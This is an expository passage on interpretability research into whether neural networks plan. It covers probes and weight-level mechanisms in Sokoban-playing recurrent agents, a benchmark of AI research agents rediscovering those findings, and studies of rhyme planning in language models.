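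The player moves one square at a time around the walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free of walls and other boxes. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. There is no opponent and no randomness.

### An agent that plays better after a pause

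In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in search algorithm or a model of the game's rules. They designed a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Each of its layers keeps a list of 32 numbers for every square of its grid and updates each list using those of the neighbouring squares. The network runs through all its layers several times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It carries its memory from one move to the next. Most later work uses DRC(3,3), which has three layers and three ticks per move.

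The agent learned by trial and error. It received 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of new levels from the same generator.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. One criterion was that a planner should do better with more time to compute, so they forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On a set of medium-difficulty levels, this improved the DRC agents' results by about 5 per cent but did not help a plain LSTM, a recurrent network without the DRC's grid-shaped memory.

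The gain shows that the agent uses the extra computation, but it doesn't show what the agent computes. The memory is blank at the start of a level, and the network may simply need a few steps to fill it with facts about the board, such as which squares would trap a box. These facts would prevent mistakes even if the network never represented a route.

The choice of levels also makes a gain more likely. To build the medium set, Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a smaller DRC network had failed to solve in ten attempts with its memory erased after every step. Carrying a computation from one step to the next is therefore likely to help on these levels. The plain LSTM is also a weak comparison because it played much worse. Even a larger version solved only 74 per cent of ordinary levels.

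The size of the gain from extra time is also hard to interpret. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that, in a retrained agent, the gain appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. It may have shrunk because the agent was already solving more of the medium levels without extra time, rather than because it planned less on them.

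### Labelling every square with its future

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself. They trained their own DRC(3,3) agent on an 8 × 8 board, and it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence its actions.

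They guessed that a network with a separate list of numbers for each square would also store its plan square by square. They therefore defined two labels for every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never" if it won't do so again in this level;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if that won't happen again.

Suppose the agent will push a box two squares to the right and then one square up, onto a target. The box's current square and the next one get the label "right", the square after that gets "up", and the target gets "never". The box labels trace a route. They depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers can assign them only after the level ends.

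The probes are very small. The main version uses 160 weights to predict a square's label from the 32 numbers for that square at one layer. The same probe serves all 64 squares, so it can't learn that the agent often visits certain parts of the board. A larger version takes the numbers for a 3 × 3 block of squares. Bush and colleagues also trained baseline probes of the same two sizes on the raw board, which records only whether each square is empty or holds a wall, a box, a target, the agent, or some combination of these.

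Accuracy would be misleading here because most squares have the label "never". The published precision and recall imply that this is true of about 80 per cent of squares for the agent's steps and 90 per cent for box pushes. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1. The F1 score for one label is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of squares with that label that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five labels. Always answering "never" would give a macro F1 of just under 0.2.

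| Input to the probe | Agent's steps, one square | Agent's steps, 3 × 3 | Box pushes, one square | Box pushes, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

As with the probe for Leela's moves, task difficulty can't explain these scores, because the probe has to give different answers for different squares of the same level and distinguish left from right. Harder levels may have longer routes, which would help a probe predict how many squares the agent will use. But when Bush and colleagues had the probes predict only whether the agent would use a square again, without the direction, the scores rose only slightly, so the probes usually detect the direction as well as the square.

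Surface cues are a more serious alternative explanation. A box beside a target will often go straight onto it, and a box against a wall can only move along the wall. The one-square baseline can't use such cues because its input excludes the neighbouring squares, and it does barely better than always predicting "never". The 3 × 3 baseline includes those squares, so it is a fairer comparison. It scores roughly twice as high as the one-square baseline, but still far below the probes on the hidden states.

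Even this floor is probably too low, because by the time the network has finished its ticks, the 32 numbers for one square can contain information from the whole board, while the baseline uses only nine squares. Bush and colleagues also tried blocks of up to 7 × 7 squares, which helped the baselines much more than the probes, but every baseline was linear. A linear predictor can't easily express a rule such as "the box will go right if there is a target to the right and no wall in between". A small nonlinear network trained on the whole board to predict the same labels would be a harder test. The ceiling is perfect prediction, at least in principle, because the trained agent always takes its first choice and the game involves no chance, so the starting board determines the whole future.

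### A plan without a timetable

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next actions. They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from the hidden states of all 64 squares. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but they did only slightly better than a baseline trained on the raw board.

The square-by-square plan helps explain why, because it specifies where a box will go but not when. If the agent has four boxes to move, or its path crosses itself, the labels alone don't determine what it will do six steps later. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent does not plan by listing its actions in order.

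The experiment shows only that a linear probe can't easily read such a list. To find the next action from the square labels, a probe has to look up the label of the square the agent is about to step onto, and that square depends on the agent's position. A linear probe can't do this kind of lookup, so it could fail even when the hidden states determine the action completely.

A researcher who had probed only for the timed actions might have concluded that the agent represented little about its future. The horizon probes for coding agents are also tied to a fixed number of steps, so they could miss a plan that specifies which edits to make but not when to make them.

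### How the routes form

Applying the probe to all 64 squares gives a map of arrows. In many levels, the arrows link each box to a target within the first few steps. Bush and colleagues found that these routes grow gradually from one tick to the next. Some extend forward from a box, others backward from a target until the two parts meet, and several routes can grow during the same tick. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, a standard planning method that works from the start and the goal at once.

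Some routes also change in ways that suggest the network evaluates them. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it there would have cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route that kept the corridor open. In another level, the routes for two boxes initially led to the same target, the only one the upper box could reach. The lower box's route then switched to a different target.

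The researchers also changed the board during play. In all five examples where they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. The researchers suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops improving them.

These examples come from levels built to make the plans easy to see, and the researchers don't report how often such revisions occur in ordinary levels. An arrow could also change because the probe stopped making an error. Averages over 1,000 levels are firmer evidence. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in each level, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the maps predicted its later behaviour better as the ticks went on. This fits gradual planning, but any network that takes time to settle on a decision would show some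 improvement.

A set of handmade levels separates these explanations better. In each one, the agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target. The target is at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point at once but blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push it aside instead. Bush and colleagues varied the length of the corridor and counted the extra steps of thinking time the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels:

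| Corridor length (squares) | Extra steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The time needed seems to depend on the length of the path the agent must walk, as we would expect if the network works out the path bit by bit. The arrows show the same thing, extending back from the far box until they reach the entrance, after which the planned first push changes. If the agent only needed time to fill a blank memory, the length of the corridor should make little difference. A delay in passing information across the board is also unlikely to explain the result. A corridor of 14 squares has to bend to fit on an 8 × 8 board, so its far end is at most seven rows or columns from the entrance. Each layer can pass information one square further, so three layers and three ticks can carry it nine squares in a single step, and walls don't block it.

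This is good evidence that, at least in these levels, thinking time helps by letting the agent work out a route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines how a similar network's weights might do this.

### Making the agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues edited the routes to test whether the agent uses them. As in the experiment that edited OthelloGPT's board, they added the probe's weights for a chosen label to a square's hidden state, which should make the network represent that label there.

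They built two kinds of level, each with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. In one, the agent can walk a short or a long path to the boxes. In the other, three boxes start beside their targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. They added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

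As a control, they repeated the edits with the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. These are the percentages of successes in 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five probes:

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
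| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained directions work far better on average, and they redirect the agent rather than just damaging its play. The researchers mark only the first square of the long route, but the agent then completes the rest and solves the level. The maps of arrows also change to show the longer route. Jenner and colleagues had no comparable intervention for Leela.

However, the random edits succeed surprisingly often. For the agent's path at layer 3, their success rate had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across the five random probes, so at least one probe must have worked in more than 40 per cent of the levels. This is probably because most of the edited squares lie on the short route, where almost any disturbance could make the agent avoid that route, leaving the long one as the only way to solve the level.

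The label "never" is also ambiguous. The agent never steps onto a wall, so the direction for "never" may partly mean "wall". Adding it to the short route might then change the network's representation of the current board rather than its plan. The agent would still have to find its way around the imaginary wall.

Bush and colleagues also tested the edits without the "never" part, leaving only the directions on the long route. Success rates fell in both kinds of level, but much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The edits to the agent's path therefore depend heavily on making the short route unattractive, and the imaginary wall could still explain part of their success. This objection applies less to the edits to box routes, although those had lower success rates in the main experiment. A stricter control would add a trained direction for the wrong label, for example "left"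 where the long route goes right, because such a vector would resemble the network's normal activity more closely than a random one does.

### A future step that changes the present push

In a further experiment on the corridor problem, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent starts one square away from the box at the entrance. Without thinking time, the agent solved none of them, because it always pushed the box onto the target and blocked the corridor. It solved most when given several extra steps to think.

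The researchers then tried to produce the same improvement without giving the agent extra time. In one version, they edited only the target square at the entrance, adding the direction that represents the agent later stepping through it into the corridor, and left the box's route unedited. If the network uses the future steps it represents to choose its present action, it should now avoid pushing the box onto that square. At layer 2 this edit was highly successful, and the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

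This is the closest match in the study to lookahead, because the agent's representation of a later step changes which way it pushes the box now. It also avoids the problem with "never", because the edit marks a square as one the agent will use. In another version, the researchers edited the box's own square to show the box moving aside. At layer 2 this did no better than random directions, but at layer 3 it was much more successful than editing the agent's later step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects the conflict between the agent's path and the box's route at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, then updates the box's route at layer 3. That would explain the pattern, but they inferred it from the results and did not test it separately.

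The evidence on stored patterns is less complete. The training levels probably contained many blocked corridors, so the network could have learned a general rule against blocking a path it needs. But to apply that rule, it would still have to compute whether it needs the path, and the thinking-time results suggest that it does this square by square. A fixed pattern for the area around the entrance would not explain why longer corridors require more thinking time.

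### Other networks and the value of a pause

Bush and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the agent saved during the first fifth of its training. The versions whose routes were easier to read also tended to gain more from thinking time. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

Results from two other DRC networks suggest that the gain from thinking time is a poor measure of planning. Five steps of thinking time let a network with nine layers and one tick per step solve an extra 5.3 per cent of medium levels, while a network with one layer and nine ticks gained only 0.8 per cent. Yet probes could decode the planned routes in both networks, and the edits could redirect both agents. The one-layer agent also solved fewer ordinary levels, 84.9 per cent compared with 94.2 per cent, so its small gain may be due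 more to limited capacity than to an absence of planning.

The researchers found similar routes in a ResNet, a network with no memory and no repeated ticks. Its 24 blocks of layers process the board once per move, much as Leela processes a chess position. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps improved until about the sixteenth, which suggests that the network computes the boxes' routes before the agent's path. Edits at the first block were very successful, even though probes were more accurate at later blocks, so the layer with the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the one where an edit has the most effect.

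### A checklist for AI researchers

The study later became a test for AI agents that do research. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave the trained Sokoban agent to Station, a system in which six AI agents run experiments and share their results. They asked whether the Sokoban agent forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour, but withheld the original paper and disabled web access. Chung had also worked on that paper. An AI grader checked Station's final reports against 11 findings:

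| Category | Findings on the checklist | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | The network represents future consequences, and probes beat a suitable baseline; predictions cover several steps; probes work on the memory layers; local probes are enough | 99.1% |
| Plan formation | Plans improve over ticks; bad routes are revised; routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets; several routes grow in parallel | 63.9% |
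| Intervention | Edits change the internal plan as intended; they use the probe's direction; they make the agent choose a long route over a short one | 60.5% |

Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 75.8 per cent of the findings, but missed the bidirectional search. Four configurations of two other AI research systems recovered between 6.1 and 19.2 per cent. One of the original paper's authors graded six of the reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the AI grader on 64 of 66 judgments.

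The score measures how closely a report matches one paper, and some of its items are choices of method, so a report could use a different kind of intervention to make a good case that the agent plans and still lose points. The paper may also have been in some models' training data, since it appeared in April 2025 and their knowledge cutoffs are later. Du and Chung argue that memory alone can't explain the result, because neither the other systems nor direct questions to the models recovered most of the findings. They found from the other systems' records that unsuitable probe targets, chosen early on, had held back the later work on plan formation and interventions.

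## Sokoban: from a probe to the mechanism behind it

Bush and colleagues showed that a probe's weights can redirect a Sokoban agent. Researchers at FAR.AI then asked how such a network builds its plan and which probe-readable information it relies on. They trained their own DRC(3,3) network, which has only 1.29 million parameters and solves 99.3 per cent of ordinary levels and 76.6 per cent of medium ones.

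*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* trained several probes and measured how well each one predicts the agent's behaviour and how well each one controls it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then traced the plan to particular weights in the same network. They published this work in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

### Reading box moves 50 steps ahead

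Four of the probes make a prediction for each square of the board:

- the direction in which a box will next move off the square;
- the direction in which the agent will next move off it;
- whether it holds the box that the agent will push next;
- whether it is the target that the agent will fill next.

The researchers trained the probes on hard levels and tested them on 1,000 medium levels. They left the first five steps of each hard level out of the training data because the plan is still forming then. The box-direction probe had an F1 score of 86.4 per cent. A similar probe on a ResNet scored 84.5 per cent and could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with 80 per cent accuracy. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that single numbers in the DRC network's hidden state predict moves up to 50 steps ahead, with AUROCs of about 0.95.

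These scores are much higher than those for coding agents, but the task is easier in one respect, because the probe doesn't have to predict what the agent will do at exactly step 50. Some distant moves may also be easy to guess from the board.

The growth of the plan is harder to explain by surface cues. When the researchers made the agent stand still at the start of a level, the probe marked more squares with a direction, the chains of arrows leading from the boxes grew longer, and the F1 score rose. The board didn't change during this time, so neither its visible features nor the level's difficulty can explain the improvement. The predictions didn't improve from one step to the next in the ResNet, which keeps no state between moves.

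### Accurate probes with little control

To test whether the agent uses what a probe detects, the researchers edited the hidden state until the probe predicted a different future, then checked whether the agent carried it out. Adding a fixed multiple of the probe's weights made the agent act at random. They therefore used the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the chosen label to a set level α:

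h′ = h + max(0, α − h · p) × p / ‖p‖²

Here h is the hidden state, p is the list of probe weights for that label, and ‖p‖² is the sum of their squares. Suppose the score h · p is −2, α is 3 and ‖p‖² is 4. The edit adds 5/4 of p to h, which raises the score by 5, to 3. If the score is already above 3, the edit changes nothing.

The researchers applied the edit at every step, tried a range of values for α and reported the result for the best one. All figures are percentages:

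| Probe | F1 score | Control, average | Control, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4 | 43.7 | 77.8 |
| Agent directions | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The next-box probe is 12 points less accurate than the box-direction probe, but its average control is only an eighth as high. It is slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe but gives slightly less control. F1 scores for different targets aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on how common each label is, but a researcher who saw only the first column would have had no reason to expect such large differences in the second.

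The two measures of control differ because the agent doesn't follow some edits. For example, it won't push a box against a wall if the box could then never reach a target. The average counts these cases as failures, even though the agent may have registered the edited plan and rejected it. The best-case figure covers all three directions other than the one the box would have taken, and counts a success if any of them worked.

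The average therefore understates the probe's influence, and the best case overstates it. With three attempts per position, the best-case figure can be up to three times the average. For agent directions, the best case is 20.7 per cent and three times the average is 21.3 per cent, so hardly any positions had more than one direction that worked. For box directions, an average of 43.7 per cent means 1.3 successful directions per position. Since at least one direction worked in 77.8 per cent of positions, those positions had about 1.7 successful directions each. This assumes that the same α was best for both measures. The box-direction edits thus often let the researchers choose where to send the box. Averaging over all moves except those that would make the level unsolvable would give a fairer figure than either column.

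Choosing the best α also raises the scores. Random variation can't add much, because the average is over 24,000 edits. But a strong edit can scramble the agent's behaviour, and a scrambled agent will sometimes make the requested move by chance. The table has no random-direction control like the one Bush and colleagues used. The low scores in the other rows suggest that scrambling produced few successes, though. If it had produced many, the search over α would probably have found them for those probes too.

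The agent may use the information even when control is low. The network may store it in several places and restore it after an edit, or use it only in certain situations. The agent seems to use agent directions only in certain situations. In one handmade level, it can reach the only box by two equally good paths. Without edits, it takes three steps to the right, turns round and goes left. When the researchers edited the agent directions on the first step, it kept to whichever path they had chosen. When the box had two equally good routes instead, editing the box directions had an effect, but editing the agent directions did not.

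The researchers conclude that the plan for the boxes takes priority and that agent directions matter where that plan leaves a choice. This may be why Bush and colleagues, who built levels with two paths, could redirect their agent's path so reliably.

The value probe is the closest of these to an outcome probe. It predicts the network's estimate of the points the agent will still earn, and explains 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in that estimate. The researchers suspect that the probe indirectly counts the squares the agent will step on, since each step subtracts 0.1 points. They looked for signs that the network stores separate values for alternative plans and found none, so the probe's high accuracy is not evidence that the network compares plans.

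### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a cycle and returns to where it was without touching a box, which loses points and leaves the board unchanged. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), an early version of the study based on behaviour alone, proposed that the agent does this to gain time for more computation.

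The timing of the cycles fits this idea. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports that half of them start by the fourth step. One wrong push early on can make a level unsolvable. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first six steps, about 75 per cent of the cycles that normally occur in the first five steps disappeared.

A more direct test made the agent stand still just before each of the 13,702 cycles found in the medium levels, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of cases, the agent then followed the same course for the next 30 steps as it had after the real cycle. In 82.4 per cent of cases, it started no new cycle for as many steps as the replaced cycle would have taken, compared with 98.8 per cent after a real cycle. So extra time without movement can usually substitute for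 a cycle.

The plan also improves faster during cycles. The F1 score of the box-direction probe rose by 1.40 percentage points per step within a cycle and by 0.84 points per step elsewhere. But the steps outside cycles came from other levels, matched only by how far into the level they occurred. If cycles are more common in hard levels, the plan may start out worse there and have more room to improve.

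*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes pacing as something the agent does on harder levels. Thinking time helps most on levels with long solutions and on levels where the agent would otherwise push a box onto a target too early. However, the thinking time a level needs has little relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, must examine to solve it. The agent also paces on the trivial one-box level with two equal paths, walking three steps out and back. Pacing seems to occur when the agent's plan is unsettled. This would happen more often on hard levels, so pacing would also track difficulty, but only indirectly.

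It is less clear whether the agent has learned to pace in order to think. An undecided agent might wander because its plan keeps changing, and standing still would remove that wandering too. The researchers argue that training would have eliminated cycles if they did much harm, since the ResNet almost never paces despite being a weaker player. But the ResNet has no memory and would repeat a cycle for ever, so training would discourage cycles in it much more strongly.

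A probe for whether the agent is currently in a cycle had an F1 score of only 31.0 per cent, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. The researchers take this to mean that the network does not represent its own pacing. It could still have learned to pace, because pacing can be useful even if the network doesn't keep track of it.

### Channels for moving soon and later

A probe adds up many numbers, which makes it hard to tell what each one does. Taufeeque and colleagues examined them separately. Each of the 32 numbers that a layer keeps per square forms a map across the whole board, which they call a channel. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and sorted them by what they seem to represent:

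| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| A direction in which boxes will move | 20 |
| A direction in which the agent will move | 10 |
| Several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unknown | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are the path channels. If a box-right channel is active on a square, a box on that square will be pushed to the right.

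To check the labels, the researchers used a linear model to predict each channel's activity. For the box channels, predictions based on the visible board and the agent's future moves had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual activity, compared with 0.21 for predictions based on the visible board alone. The visible board is a weak baseline here because the model used only one nearby square at a time, but the gap shows that the channels contain much more than information about what is on nearby squares.

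Some path channels represent moves within about the next 10 steps, and others represent moves about 10 to 50 steps away. The channels therefore encode roughly when each move will happen, which the probes' square-by-square labels do not. Suppose one box will be pushed to the right across a square, and another will later be pushed down from the same square. At first, the short-term right channel is active and suppresses the short-term down channel, while a long-term channel represents the later move. After the first push, the suppression ends and the down move passes from the long-term channel to the short-term down channel.

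The researchers then removed what these channels carry over from earlier steps. At each step, they replaced the channels' contents with what the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with a blank memory. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of medium levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference between the two groups.

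Editing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than editing along a probe's direction. By the best-case measure, the box channels scored 86.3 per cent and the box-direction probe 82.5 (slightly above its earlier 77.8). The improvement was much larger for the agent's movements, from 20.7 per cent with the probe to 53.2 with the channels. Positions in which the agent is pushing a box lower even that second figure, because the agent's own channels have little effect there. The agent-direction probe therefore did poorly largely because of the probe and the test, not because the agent failed to use the information.

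### How the network builds one path

The path channels grow through kernels, which are 3 × 3 tables of weights. A kernel updates a channel's value at a square using the values of the same channel or another one at that square and its eight neighbours. The network applies the same kernels everywhere on the board.

Plan extension kernels lengthen a path one square at a time. If "right" is active on a square, a forward kernel activates "right" on the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it on the square to the left. Other kernels add turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These turn kernels have smaller weights, so a path continues straight when it can. Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values that stop the extension.

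Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20 × 20 level, four times the area of the boards used in training:

1. Kernels that read the board start one piece of path at the box and another at the target. The piece at the target grows backwards, towards where the box must come from.
2. The backward piece reaches a junction. It could go straight up, using a box-down channel (because the box would travel down), or turn left, using a box-right channel. The straight extension is stronger and suppresses the turn.
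3. Further up, the path meets a wall, turns and runs into a second wall.
4. The second wall makes the box-right channel strongly negative. The extension kernels that built the path now carry this negative value back along it, which weakens "down" at the junction.
5. The box-right channel takes over at the junction. The path grows to the left and joins the piece that started at the box.

The wall stops the path at step 5 of the level, and the corrected path is in place by step 9. To test this explanation, the researchers forced the negative values near the second wall to be positive. The network then stopped backtracking and drew a path straight through the wall.

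Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this intervention on moments from 512 levels when part of a plan had suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the fact that negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as suppressing rival directions. Because they chose moments that already looked like backtracking, these figures support the proposed cause but don't show how often backtracking occurs.

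The researchers also tested the suppression of rival directions separately. In a level where a box can go down and then right, or right and then down, both routes are active at first, but "down" soon dominates at the box's square. When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

### What the mechanism explains, and what it leaves open

For Leela, the hardest alternative to exclude was a store of learned patterns that span several moves. The Sokoban kernels make that explanation much less plausible for routes around walls. They contain local rules about how a box can move from one square to the next, and the network combines these rules into routes on boards larger than any it trained on. The original output stage accepts only 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a small readout for the larger ones. Still, the kernels are themselves learned,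 and they favour straight lines even when another route is better.

Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers predict and repair failures. On large boards, the activity fades as a path grows, so the path never connects distant boxes and targets. A probe could have shown the path stopping short, but it would not have shown which weights to change. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, up from 15 × 15. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop in one 40 × 40 level.

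The mechanism also predicts that the network can choose the longer of two routes. It usually finds the shorter one without measuring length, because the shorter route's two ends meet sooner. The researchers started the network with two nearly finished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each lacking its last two squares. The network chose the longer one, which reached the target with stronger activity because it arrived in a straight line. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. The competition between routes is thus a limited form of comparison, based on strength of activity rather than an estimate of each route's length.

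Similar path channels and extension kernels appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points, though the suppression between directions was clear in most of them but not all. The description also simplifies the network. The kernels match the expected pattern when averaged over channels, but most of the individual kernels shown do not. The 21 unlabelled channels sometimes matter, apparently more on difficult levels. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change the chosen plan for no clear reason.

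The largest gap concerns how the boxes affect one another. The kernels extend a path for each box separately, but much of the difficulty of Sokoban is in pushing the boxes in an order that keeps them out of each other's way. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. In one level, the network pushes a box onto a target, removes it to make room for a second box, and repeats the exchange endlessly. Such failures are rare, so the network must usually coordinate the boxes in some way that the known kernels don't account for.

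## Rhyming verse: when a language model has chosen a word in advance

A rhyme is the closest thing in a language model to a Sokoban agent's route. The last word of a couplet has to fit the meaning of its own line and the sound of the line before, so a model could do well by choosing that word early and writing towards it. Researchers can also identify the word, train a probe to predict it and try to replace it.

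In 2025, a team at Anthropic gave the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team analysed the model's computation with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks it into features, most of which respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. The team also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and 70 per cent of the lines then ended with the injected word.

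This is strong evidence that the model can write towards a chosen word, but it may not always do so. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Claude's hidden states aren't public, so later studies have looked for the same behaviour in open models.

### The previous line as a surface cue

Rhyme has its own surface cue, because the end of the first line restricts the last word of the second. After a line ending in "fright", the next rhyme will probably be "night", "light" or one of a few other words. A probe at the line break could learn which words usually complete each rhyme. The hidden state would only need to contain the sound of "fright", which the model can copy from the previous word.

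Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to predict the last word of couplets completed by models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the words of the second line. Their advantage over probes at the first word of the second line generally grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest.

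The negative control was the same kind of probe trained on ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of documents. Its accuracy fell as the target moved further ahead, and at eight tokens it was no better than a baseline based only on how common each word is. The rhyme in the couplets comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, so the two tests cover a similar distance. The control therefore shows that a linear probe can't generally predict a word that far ahead from hidden states.

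A baseline from ordinary text doesn't rule out the surface cue, because ordinary text rarely restricts the eighth word ahead as tightly as a rhyme does. A better baseline would be a predictor that used only the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui's results suggest that this baseline would score high, since probes on that word's hidden state did best in early layers, where the state mostly reflects the word itself. The weaker scores within the second line are also evidence against the idea that the model picks its rhyme at the line break and keeps it in its hidden states as it writes. They fit a model that looks back at the first line when it has to produce the rhyme.

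### Changing the line break but not the rhyme word

In one comparison, Ma and Rui set up a conflict between the visible rhyme word and the hidden state at the line break. They kept a first line ending in "fright" but replaced the hidden state at its line break with one from the same line ending in "fear". If the second line then rhymes with "fear", the model must be using information stored at the line break, because the visible word is still "fright". The paired words have similar meanings, so a change of subject is unlikely to explain the result.

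They also tried replacing the hidden state of the rhyme word itself. These are the percentages of second lines that took the new rhyme when they replaced the state at every layer, based on 100 lines per figure:

| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3 27B clearly used the hidden state at the line break to produce the rhyme. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, probes could predict the rhyme from that state, but replacing it had almost no effect on the rhyme. In Gemma-3 27B, replacing the rhyme word's state worked in early layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30, where replacing the line break's state began to work. The largest effect at a single layer was 63 per cent, but the test used only five pairs of prompts,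 and the effect ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across them.

Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads pass along produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, while doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect. Gemma-3 27B therefore uses the information at the line break, but this may be only the sound of the previous line, copied one or two tokens forward. Because any word with the new rhyme counts as a success, the test doesn't show that the model had chosen a particular word. The result for Claude is stronger evidence of such a choice, because the researchers found and changed features for individual words.

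Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *What's the Plan?* when they steered 23 open models. They calculated the average difference between hidden states for lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single token. Steering at the rhyme word worked in all the models, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

A strong effect at the line break may be unrelated to the rhyme. When Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, that word opened the next line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", kept the original rhyme. Jacopin then replaced the line break's whole hidden state with one from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The second line took the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be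 due to chance. The two hidden states differed measurably, so the line break contained information about the rhyme word that the model didn't use for the rhyme.

A failed replacement at the line break doesn't prove that a model never uses that position, because the model can still attend to the original rhyme word, which may override the replacement. Maar and colleagues suggest that information coming directly from that word weakens their steering at the line break. Repeating the replacement while blocking attention to the rhyme word would test this.

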